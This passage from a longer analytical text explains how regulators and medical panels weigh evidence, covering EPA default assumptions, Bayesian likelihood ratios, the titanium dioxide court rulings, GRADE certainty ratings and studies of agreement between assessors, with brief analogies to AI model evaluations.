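Sometimes regulators have no good evidence to weigh. If a pesticide gives rats tumours at high doses, there may be no study of people who eat traces of it. The EPA fills such gaps with *default assumptions*, which combine general scientific knowledge with a policy of protecting health. Unless there is good evidence about how the chemical causes tumours, staff assume that tumours in animals are relevant to humans. They also assume that at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose, so that any dose carries some risk.

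Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats at a daily dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. By default, the EPA converts oral doses between species in proportion to body weight raised to the power of 3/4. For a 250-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, this makes the rats' dose equivalent to about 10 milligrams per kilogram in the person. A straight line from there to zero gives a risk of 1% at 1 milligram per kilogram, and 1 in 10,000 at 0.01. (The EPA generally starts from the lower end of the uncertainty range around the dose, which makes the estimated risk higher.)

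Nobody has observed that risk of 1 in 10,000. If researchers showed that the chemical causes tumours only by killing cells, and kills hardly any below 5 milligrams per kilogram, the estimated risk at 0.01 could fall almost to zero. So the default can affect the estimate far more than the rat study does.

The EPA acknowledges that its procedures are "more likely to overstate than understate" a hazard or risk. Before 2005, staff started from default assumptions and needed a reason to depart from them. Now they start from the evidence and use a default only where the evidence leaves a gap. This may change less than it seems, because the EPA chose not to set step-by-step criteria for when to use a default. In 1994, a US National Research Council committee had failed to agree on criteria for departing from defaults. Some members wanted the alternative to be scientifically plausible and also tend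 to protect health, while others emphasized plausibility.

Defaults can also hide how cautious an estimate is. EPA concedes that an official who sees results from only one set of procedures may find it hard to tell how much protection is built in. It therefore encourages staff to also present results from alternative models that have significant biological support.

### Combining evidence by calculation

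There is a mathematical rule for combining lines of evidence, which follows from Bayes' theorem. It uses odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. For each line of evidence, the assessor estimates a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of getting that result if the hazard is real, divided by the probability of getting it if it isn't. If a laboratory test is positive for 60% of carcinogens and 20% of harmless chemicals, a positive result has a ratio of 3. When the lines are independent, the assessor multiplies:

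posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A prior probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Three independent lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together multiply those odds by 27. The posterior odds are therefore 27:9, or 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

If all three lines repeat one source, such as three reviews of the same rat study, the second and third add nothing, so the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the lines are partly dependent, the probability falls between the values for independent and fully dependent lines. For example, if the second and third each raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5 once the assessor knows the first result, the probability is about 43%.

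Dependence is often less obvious than this. In the talc evaluation, asbestos could have raised the rate of ovarian cancer among both the powder users and the paper workers, so the two groups of studies supported each other less than they seemed to. AI benchmark results can be dependent in the same way. A perfect score on a second set of old browser flaws would have added little to the evidence from Astra's score on ExploitBench, because the model might have seen both sets in training.

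Hardy and colleagues add that dependence between studies can also make evidence stronger. Suppose two studies used the same exposure measurements, and a false positive in one would require the opposite measurement error from a false positive in the other. One error can't explain both results, so together they are more convincing than two unrelated studies would be.

The arithmetic is easy, but good ratios are hard to find. Researchers can count how often a standard laboratory test is right about chemicals whose effects are already known. Drug regulators collected some evidence of this kind when they had companies predict the results of rat studies before running them. No such record exists for an unusual mixture of worker studies, mouse tumours and cell experiments, so experts would have to guess the ratios.

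The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the same three independent lines of evidence give a probability of only 21%, so two experts who agree about every study can still reach different conclusions about the chemical. An explicit calculation at least lets them see where they differ. I would be wary of any single figure it produces, but testing how the answer changes with the prior and with the dependence between lines of evidence would improve many written assessments.

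### A phrase or a method

Douglas Weed, an epidemiologist, reviewed 92 papers that used the term "weight of evidence" and reported in 2005 that many used it as a metaphor for a collection of studies or for a method they didn't describe. In 2014 another National Research Council committee, which was reviewing the EPA's chemical assessments, called the phrase "far too vague" to be of much scientific use and preferred "evidence integration".

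Besides a new name, which wouldn't help much by itself, the committee wanted the EPA to make its reasoning more structured and to develop the ability to do Bayesian calculations. EFSA kept the old name but defined it and set out a procedure. That answers Weed's complaint, since anyone can now check whether a panel grouped its evidence, judged how reliable and relevant it was, and explained any conflicts. Two panels could still reach different conclusions, because they could follow every step and give the same study different weights.

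In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga asked whether any rule for combining unlike evidence could be acceptable. He treated lines of evidence as voters who rank the possible hypotheses, and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about elections. Three conditions on such a rule seem reasonable. If every line of evidence ranks one hypothesis above another, the overall ranking should too. No single line should always determine the result. The order of any two hypotheses should depend only on how the lines rank those two. The theorem shows that with three or more hypotheses, no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings.

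Arrow's theorem is correct, but it matters less for evidence than for elections. A ranking shows only which hypothesis a study favours, whereas a likelihood ratio also shows how strongly, and the theorem doesn't rule out combining likelihood ratios. Its ban on dictators is also less compelling for evidence, because studies, unlike votes, don't have to count equally. That is why sufficient human evidence puts an agent in IARC's Group 1 whatever the animal studies found. Stegenga's argument is more troubling when assessors have only rough grades and no credible ratios, which is often the case for regulators.

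### The cost of being wrong

Even a perfect calculation wouldn't tell a regulator how much evidence is enough. OECD contrasts the 95% confidence that scientists typically want before they reject the hypothesis of no effect with the "more likely than not" standard that may be enough in risk assessment. (The two aren't really on the same scale, because a statistically significant result doesn't mean that the hazard is 95% likely to be real.)

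The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that the standard should depend on the consequences of a mistake. In the simplest version, a regulator compares the harm from a false alarm, F, with the harm from missing a real hazard, M. Acting is the better choice when the probability of a hazard is greater than F ÷ (F + M). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10% if missing the hazard is nine times as harmful. For the chemical in the earlier example, which reached 25%, the regulator would act under the second threshold but not the first.

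Douglas showed in a 2000 paper that the consequences of error matter before anyone calculates a probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, to see whether dioxin had caused tumours, came to different counts. Someone has to decide whether to call a borderline slide a tumour, which makes a false alarm more likely, or normal, which makes a missed hazard more likely. Scientists could report the 25% and leave officials to weigh the consequences, roughly as EFSA's experts do when they give a range of answers and their probabilities, but they would already have made such decisions in reaching that figure.

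Douglas thinks the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists require but can never count as evidence, so scientists still aren't free to believe whatever would be convenient. The EPA's defaults are a reasonable way to apply this principle. The agency publicly chose to err on the side of caution before anyone knew which chemicals would be affected, and people who dislike the policy can argue against it. But the defaults can't cover every borderline slide, so individual scientists will still have to make some of these choices.

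### Titanium dioxide in court

In the European Union, companies can ask judges to review how experts weighed the evidence. Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys, did so after the European Commission classified some of its powders as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled.

France proposed the category of "presumed" carcinogen in 2016. The following year, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus on the weaker category of "suspected", according to the EU General Court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The Commission then made that classification binding for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are no more than 10 micrometres across.

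The dispute centred on one study, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Lungs can clear only a limited amount of dust, and if the rats' lungs were too overloaded, the tumours would be little evidence of whether titanium dioxide itself causes cancer. The committee had used the density of single particles to estimate how much space the dust took up. But very small particles tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense. If a clump is half as dense as a single particle, the same weight of dust fills twice the space. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload.

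The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The judges found that the committee had not accounted for the clumping, which made its finding of an acceptable overload "implausible" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). The Commission had made the same error because it relied on the committee.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the court was wrong to call one study decisive because the committee had weighed many together. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Court of Justice rejected this argument. Experts can consider all the evidence and still give one study the most weight, using the others as support. If that study has a serious flaw, they can't defend the conclusion by pointing to how many other studies they read.

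The appeal failed on 1 August 2025, although Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the court, had recommended overturning the annulment. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself a scientific question, whether the committee's density figure was appropriate. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered every relevant factor.

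This distinction is subtle, because judges can't call clumping relevant without forming some view of the science. But it still gives experts a standard they can meet. If the committee had discussed the clumping and given good reasons why the overload was acceptable anyway, its opinion would have been much harder to challenge.

The General Court gave a second reason for the annulment. EU law allows a cancer classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and the judges held that tumours from overloaded lungs resulted from the form and quantity of the dust. IARC's approach would not exclude such a substance, because IARC defines a hazard as something that can cause harm under some circumstances. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on other grounds and did not need to rule on this point, so it remains unclear how EU law should treat other dusts that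 cause tumours in the same way.

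## How does GRADE rate the certainty of medical evidence?

The classification of titanium dioxide failed in court because the experts had relied mainly on one study and missed something that might have undermined it. Medical panels can make the same mistake. GRADE reduces this risk by having panels check for a fixed list of weaknesses and explain each decision to lower their confidence. Panels still use their own judgement, as experts do at EFSA, but they express the result as one of four standard levels.

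Gordon Guyatt, the Canadian physician who coined the term "evidence-based medicine", acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that GRADE's guidance grew over 20 years into a poorly organised collection of papers, some of them out of date. He and his colleagues therefore restated the essentials that year as Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ*.

### One outcome at a time

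A GRADE assessment begins with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For example, among adults with pneumonia (population), does treatment with steroids (intervention) lead to fewer deaths (outcome) than treatment without them (comparison)? The question in an uplift trial has the same parts, with access to an AI model as the intervention.

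The reviewers then gather the relevant studies and rate them together, separately for each outcome, because the same trials can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. For example, patients who know which treatment they received may describe their pain differently, but researchers will still count the deaths correctly.

*Certainty of evidence* is how confident reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold or within a stated range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives wording for each level of certainty.

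| Certainty | Wording for a treatment that seems to help |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment improves the outcome |

With GRADE, a reader who sees "may" knows that the reviewers found problems serious enough to lower the certainty of the evidence by two levels, and can look up what those problems were. OpenAI's verbs about Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets", were not tied to defined levels of certainty in this way.

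### Where the rating starts

GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, even in things nobody measured. Observational studies start at low certainty because statistical adjustment can't fully remove confounding.

GRADE makes an exception for harms that almost never happen without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group, but it can still provide high-certainty evidence of harm because hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month.

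### Reasons to rate down

Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. They usually lower it by one level for each, or by two if the problem is very serious.

*Risk of bias* concerns flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting doctors know who would get the treatment next. The reviewers label each study as low or high risk. If high-risk studies carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the statistical weight in the pooled result, the reviewers generally rate down. Otherwise they check whether the flaws seem to have mattered. High-risk trials of steroids for pneumonia found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while low-risk trials found a reduction of 1 day. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down.

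The rating depends on how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues found that some published reviews required one flaw, while others required two or three. They consider one or two reasonable but admit that no one knows how often a risk of bias produces bias.

*Inconsistency* means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain and the reviewers can't find out why. *Publication bias* arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Among 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers seldom have a regulator's files to compare with the journals, so they rate down when they strongly suspect publication bias, for example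 when all the studies are small and companies paid for most of them.

### Indirectness

*Indirectness* is the gap between what researchers studied and the question the panel has to answer. It is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If trials include both young and old patients, reviewers can test whether the treatment works differently in the two groups. If nearly all the patients are young and the question is about old ones, reviewers can't reliably test this and have to judge whether the effect would carry over.

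*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) says that differences between patients often matter less than people expect. A treatment that halves deaths in one group usually comes close to halving them in another, even if the second group has far more deaths to begin with. Poor comparisons are a more common problem. In eight trials, manufacturers compared their newer antipsychotic drugs with a fixed dose of an older drug that was well above the recommended amount, which made the newer drugs look less toxic by comparison.

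The greatest concern is a *surrogate outcome*, something researchers measure in place of what patients care about. In people with kidney failure, disturbed calcium and phosphate levels can lead to broken bones. A drug that corrects the disturbance may not prevent fractures, so reviewers might rate the certainty down by two levels if the trials measured only calcium and phosphate. Bone density is a better guide to fractures, so reviewers might rate down by only one level if the trials measured that instead.

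Good evidence can also become indirect when technology changes. Blood sugar sensors have changed so quickly that panels must either discard trials of obsolete devices or use them with a lower certainty rating. Evaluators of AI models face a similar choice when their best study used last year's model.

An indirect study can be more useful than a direct one. Reviewers asked whether patients on dialysis would bleed more with a mechanical heart valve, which requires long-term anticoagulant drugs, than with one made from animal tissue. The observational studies of these patients gave only very low certainty, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other patients, who had about three times as much bleeding with warfarin as with placebo. The reviewers rated this evidence down for indirectness but still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would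 increase bleeding.

### Imprecision and the choice of threshold

*Imprecision* is uncertainty from having too few observations. Reviewers judge it from the 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, and rate the evidence down if that range crosses a threshold they choose. They can set the threshold at zero, to judge whether there is any effect, or at the smallest effect patients would consider important.

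In the pneumonia trials, patients given steroids had 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Guyatt and colleagues work out the imprecision rating for thresholds of 0, 5 and 10, and the last row of the table applies their rule to a threshold of 30. The table assumes the evidence has no other problems.

| Threshold (fewer deaths per 1,000) | Does the interval cross it? | Certainty | Conclusion |
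|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | High | Steroids reduce deaths |
| 5 | No | High | Steroids bring an important reduction in deaths |
| 10 | Yes | Moderate | Steroids likely bring an important reduction in deaths |
| 30 | Yes | Moderate | Steroids likely have little to no effect on deaths |

The conclusion reverses in the last row because 29 is below the threshold of 30, so the reviewers are rating their certainty that the effect is unimportant. Few people would call 29 deaths per 1,000 unimportant, but a panel could easily face the same reversal with a milder outcome, such as days of coughing. This is a good reason to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

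The rule is also rather coarse. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve and we know nothing else about steroids, there is about a 95% chance that the true reduction is greater than 10 per 1,000, but only about a 53% chance that it is greater than 28. The interval crosses both thresholds, so the reviewers would rate down in either case and might write "likely" for both. They can avoid this by rating down twice if "may" seems more accurate. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that certainty is a continuum, which is true but doesn't tell reviewers where to divide it.

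Reviewers should usually rate certainty down two levels if the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a lower dose of steroids led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Both ends exceed the threshold of 10 per 1,000 for an important difference, so the lower dose could have either prevented or caused an important number of deaths.

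Small studies with dramatic results need another check, because such results often disappear when researchers repeat the study. If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than about 30% or 40%, reviewers calculate how many patients a single trial would need to detect a modest effect. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a stroke. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 1,800 patients. If all the studies together have fewer, reviewers lower the certainty rating even though the confidence interval doesn't cross the threshold. For very small samples, Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a question-and-answer page, lets them lower it by three levels.

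### A rating from start to finish

Mitral stenosis is a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Doctors can widen the valve with an operation or with a balloon on a thin tube, and a review compared how well the two methods prevent symptoms of heart failure in the long term. Guyatt and colleagues report the full rating of the evidence.

The review found six randomised trials with 458 patients, so the evidence started at high certainty. The trials measured the area of the valve opening after 30 months rather than long-term symptoms. Patients with larger openings generally have fewer symptoms, but the reviewers rated the evidence down one level for indirectness, to moderate.

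The average difference in area between the two groups was 0.13 square centimetres, with an interval from 0.09 in favour of one procedure to 0.35 in favour of the other. The reviewers lowered the rating again, to low, for imprecision, and then to very low because the trials disagreed with one another.

So six randomised trials left the reviewers very uncertain about the outcome that mattered to patients. This may seem harsh, but the trials would have deserved a better rating if the question had been about the size of the valve opening. (Very low certainty isn't evidence that the two procedures are equally good.)

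### Reasons to rate up

Reviewers can rate observational evidence above low certainty if the studies have no serious flaws. They consider adding one level if the treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, since confounding is unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify moderate certainty.

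Reviewers can also rate up their certainty if the effect grows with the dose, though this can mislead them. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

Core GRADE keeps only these two reasons. The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* includes a third from the fuller system, which applies when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller. For example, if doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients and those patients still outlived the ones who didn't get it, the drug probably works better than the study suggests.

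### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE treats the decision to recommend a treatment as a separate judgement from the certainty of the evidence. For example, a panel could be highly certain that a cancer drug adds three months of life and causes severe nausea, yet still be unsure whether to recommend it. Andrews (2013) defines the strength of a recommendation as how confident the panel can be that the desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones. That confidence depends on the evidence, on what patients value and, for many panels, on cost.

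A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would make the same choice. A conditional one means that many would choose differently, so doctors should discuss the options with them. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says that when certainty is low, panels should make conditional recommendations except in special circumstances.

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, lists five such circumstances. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

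| What the panel knows | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening situation | Use it |
| The benefit is doubtful, but the harm or cost is clear | Don't use it |
| Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Use the safer or cheaper one |
| Two treatments clearly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Avoid the one that may be more harmful |
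| The benefit is clear but modest, and there may be a catastrophic harm | Don't use it |

The last row applies Heather Douglas's argument about the cost of mistakes, since a mistaken warning would cost patients only a modest benefit.

These exceptions have been common. Paul Alexander and colleagues reported in 2014 that 160 of the 289 strong World Health Organization recommendations they examined were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of those surely fit the table. But a panel can also label a recommendation "strong" because it fears that doctors will ignore anything weaker. The separate certainty rating at least lets readers see when a strong recommendation is based on weak evidence.

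### Evidence from outside clinical trials

Most human evidence about pollutants is observational, so under GRADE it starts at low certainty. In 2016 Rebecca Morgan and colleagues argued in *Environment International* that GRADE could work for environmental and occupational health, with exposure in place of treatment. They thought the hardest unsolved problem was how to combine human, animal, cell and computer studies.

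The US National Toxicology Program had by then adapted GRADE for this purpose. Its version sets the starting level of certainty by counting how many of four features a study has: the researchers controlled the exposure, the exposure came before the outcome, the data were on individuals, and there was a comparison group. A good cohort study has three and starts at moderate. Animal experiments can have all four and start at high, but that rating is for effects in animals, and the assessors decide separately what it means for people. In 2016 the programme used the method on PFOA, a chemical once used to make non-stick coatings. It had high confidence that PFOA weakened the immune response in animals and moderate confidence that it did so in humans, and concluded that it was a presumed immune hazard to people.

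Laboratory studies of cells are harder to include. *Application of Evidence-Based Methods to Construct Mechanism-Driven Chemical Assessment Frameworks* (Hoffmann, Aiassa and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 workshop where speakers said the field lacked established ways to judge whether a cell study is biased or how much confidence a body of such studies deserves. Randomisation and blinding are hard to apply to cell studies. Speakers also said that standard animal studies identify about half of the drugs that damage the human liver, while tests on human cells identify up to 60%. If that is right, it is hard to justify ranking all animal studies above all cell studies.

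For non-randomised studies of people, reviewers can use ROBINS-I, a tool for comparing each study with an imaginary ideal trial of the same question. Because the tool already covers confounding, reviewers who use it start these studies at high certainty and then rate them down for any problems they find. Guyatt and colleagues expect the final rating to match the one from the usual method, which starts at low. Starting high has the advantage of making reviewers say what the confounding might be, but ROBINS-I is slow and difficult to use, and research teams have often used its first version incorrectly.

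GRADE can also rate the certainty of results from mathematical models, which panels need when no study has lasted long enough or included the right population. Jan Brożek and colleagues set out the approach in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2021, concluding that the usual reasons for rating certainty up or down still apply, but that certainty depends on both the model and its input data. A panel can build a new model for its question, adapt an existing one, or compare the results of several.

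The EPA draws a straight line from high doses in rats to low doses in people. This example shows why both matter, since even a perfect rat study wouldn't establish that the line is straight. Brożek and colleagues left the detailed rules for rating each weakness to later work.

### The dispute over mechanisms

Critics have long complained that GRADE has no separate place for evidence about how a treatment works. In 2014 Brendan Clarke and colleagues, mostly philosophers, argued in the journal *Topoi* that medical grading systems wrongly treat such evidence as inferior to trials. They see the two as complementary, because evidence about how a treatment works helps explain the differences in outcomes that trials find.

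A trial that Leonard Leibovici published in the *BMJ* in 2001 is a good test of GRADE. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections 4 to 10 years earlier, divided the patients at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. That group turned out to have had significantly shorter hospital stays. Leibovici meant the study as a warning. Under GRADE it would start at high certainty, and none of the five reasons to rate down covers the obvious objection that prayer can't shorten a hospital stay that ended years ago.

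Defenders of GRADE reply that convincing mechanisms have often misled doctors. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a large trial reported in 1991, 63 patients died on two of these drugs, compared with 26 in a placebo group of almost the same size. Guyatt and colleagues call inferences from basic research "less secure" than direct evidence from patients, and cite the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against covid-19.

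They also point out that reviewers using GRADE do consider mechanisms when they judge indirectness. Trials in 2020 and 2021 had shown that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less well. No one had tried them in patients with omicron. The organization's panel decided that the earlier trials were now very indirect evidence and made strong recommendations against the drugs.

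Here, laboratory evidence overturned a recommendation based on randomised trials by lowering confidence in a benefit. But GRADE does not list mechanistic evidence among its reasons for rating certainty up. Evidence for an observational link starts at low certainty whether or not its mechanism is understood. In IARC's system, by contrast, strong mechanistic evidence can raise an agent's classification by one or more categories.

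Some of this difference makes sense because the two systems answer different questions. A treatment can affect the body in many ways, and patients experience the combined effect. The heart drugs suppressed irregular beats as intended but did more harm than good. Understanding one mechanism is therefore a poor way to predict whether a treatment will help overall. Good evidence for one complete mechanism does much more to show that a chemical is a hazard.

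## Do different assessors reach the same conclusion?

IARC and GRADE treat mechanistic evidence so differently that they will sometimes disagree about the same body of research. It would be more worrying if competent people couldn't agree when they asked the same question, or even followed the same rules, because a conclusion would then depend partly on who happened to be on the panel.

### Twenty-nine assessments of one solvent

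Trichloroethylene is a solvent that factories use to remove grease from metal. *The Use and Evaluation of Primary Data* (Rudén, 2001) compared 29 assessments of whether the solvent causes cancer and found that they reached different conclusions.

Rudén's doctoral thesis, *From data to decision*, found that new studies published over time could not explain all the differences between the assessors' conclusions. The thesis added a thirtieth assessment. Rudén built a database of which studies were available to each group of assessors, which ones they used and how they interpreted them. The assessors had missed or left out a surprising amount of the available research, and they hadn't all left out the same studies. Rudén thought that a biased choice of studies may have influenced some of the conclusions.

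Assessors also interpreted the same study in different ways. Her companion paper, *Interpretations of primary carcinogenicity data in 29 trichloroethylene risk assessments* (2001), discusses two main reasons. Assessors disagreed about the statistics and about whether a result in animals had any toxicological relevance.

The human studies were no easier to interpret. Scott and Chiu (2006), in *Trichloroethylene Cancer Epidemiology*, identify four issues that affect how people read them: whether researchers count cases of cancer or only deaths, how they classify lymphomas (cancers of the lymphatic system), how they work out who was exposed, and how they decide whether a link is causal. A study that counts only deaths misses everyone who survived, so it can easily overlook an increase in a cancer that doctors often cure. An assessor who relies on such studies may therefore see less evidence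 of harm than one who relies on studies of cases.

Rudén's thesis also examined the European Union's system for classifying chemicals, in which experts from different organisations evaluated the same data. The classification criteria could still allow more than one category for a substance. The main disputes were about policy, and more research would not easily settle them. Rudén considered the different interpretations of trichloroethylene scientifically acceptable, so the disagreement didn't show that anyone had made a mistake.

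The two best-known assessors, IARC and the EPA, eventually agreed that the solvent trichloroethylene is carcinogenic to humans. Rusyn, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Trichloroethylene*, explain why an IARC working group put it in Group 1 in 2012, and Chiu, Jinot and colleagues (2012), in *Human Health Effects of Trichloroethylene*, set out the EPA's conclusion. IARC used a table and the EPA used a narrative, but this difference didn't change the conclusion once the evidence was strong enough.

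### How to measure agreement

Rudén compared finished assessments by people who worked at different times and often under different rules. Other researchers have run a more controlled test, in which several people separately rate the same evidence under the same rules.

The percentage of ratings that match is a misleading measure, because two people who chose labels at random would sometimes agree. Researchers often use *kappa* instead, which corrects for this:

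kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each label half of 100 results as precise and half as imprecise. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial.

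Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if nearly every result gets the same label. Suppose each reviewer labels 90 of the 100 results as direct, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. An alternative called AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the same ratings. Figures from studies that use different statistics are therefore only roughly comparable.

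### Agreement among people who use GRADE

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) report the most encouraging results in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

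The members' first impressions agreed no better than the students' did, so expertise without the rules did not improve agreement. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same evidence twice. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop GRADE, which gave them an interest in the result.

These figures probably overstate how reliable one person's rating is. Reliability increased to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters, and to between 0.79 and 0.84 with four. That is the pattern to expect from averaging several people's ratings, because individual errors partly cancel out. If one person's ratings have a reliability of *r*, the standard formula for the average of *n* people is:

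reliability of the average = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.67 for two people, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four, close to the reported figures. So 0.66 and 0.72 probably describe the average of two people's ratings, and a single rater's reliability would be about 0.5 or slightly higher. That is still a large improvement on a single unaided impression, which the same calculation puts below 0.2.

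Two other studies found much less agreement. *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) tested a system closely related to GRADE that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had developed for its review centres. Twenty-two experienced reviewers completed ten exercises based on published reviews of drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. All ten exercises included randomised trials, and six also included observational studies. Each reviewer worked alone, then compared answers with a colleague and agreed on a joint rating.

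In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three reviews from their own research centre, with two people rating each one. The reviews covered treatments for bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants), torn shoulder tendons and pain after a hip fracture.

| Judgement | Hartling and colleagues: kappa in each review | Berkman and colleagues: AC1 for randomised trials | Berkman and colleagues: AC1 for observational studies |
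|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41, none, 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.84, 0.37, 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Directness | None | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.18, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | 0.44, none, 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 for all ten exercises |

("None" means that at least one rater gave the same answer every time, so the researchers could not calculate a useful kappa.)

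Precision was the least reproducible judgement overall. To judge it, reviewers need to know the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and in many fields nobody has established this. They also had trouble when no one had pooled the studies, because they had no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold. Hartling and colleagues weren't sure how to apply the rules to a treatment that seemed to make no difference.

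A numerical guide can help assessors agree on whether studies' results are consistent. Hartling and colleagues used I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance. They generally called results consistent if I² was below 20% and inconsistent if it was above 50%. They didn't always follow this guide, but in two of the three reviews they agreed far more about consistency than about any other judgement for which they could calculate kappa.

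Reviewers agreed least on the risk of bias in observational studies, with an AC1 of only 0.11. Berkman and colleagues think this was mostly because they hadn't fully explained how the original reviewers had judged the studies' quality. Yet only about 10% of the reviewers found this rating difficult, compared with about 18% for the precision of randomised trials. People can disagree widely about a judgement that each of them finds easy, so a panel can't rely on its members to notice which questions need a second opinion.

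In Berkman and colleagues' study, agreement on the separate judgements did not predict agreement on the overall grade. The more experienced reviewers tended to agree more than the others on the separate judgements but less on the overall grade. Hartling and colleagues found that some of their own raters gave a "low" rating whenever there was any evidence and kept "very low" for outcomes with none.

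After the members of each pair compared answers, agreement (AC1) on the precision of randomised trials rose from 0.23 to 0.47, but agreement on the overall grade rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Each pair had settled on an answer, but it often differed from the other pairs' answers. Mustafa and colleagues found that consensus ratings were no more reliable than separate ones. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have reached the same conclusion.

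These studies and Mustafa and colleagues' probably got different results partly because they used different kinds of evidence. Berkman and colleagues deliberately chose complicated evidence, and only one of their ten exercises included a meta-analysis, on which the reviewers agreed substantially. Mustafa and colleagues used evidence that earlier reviewers had combined quantitatively, and their raters had completed two training exercises. GRADE seems fairly reproducible when trained people rate tidy evidence, and much less so when the evidence is a mixture.

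### Glyphosate

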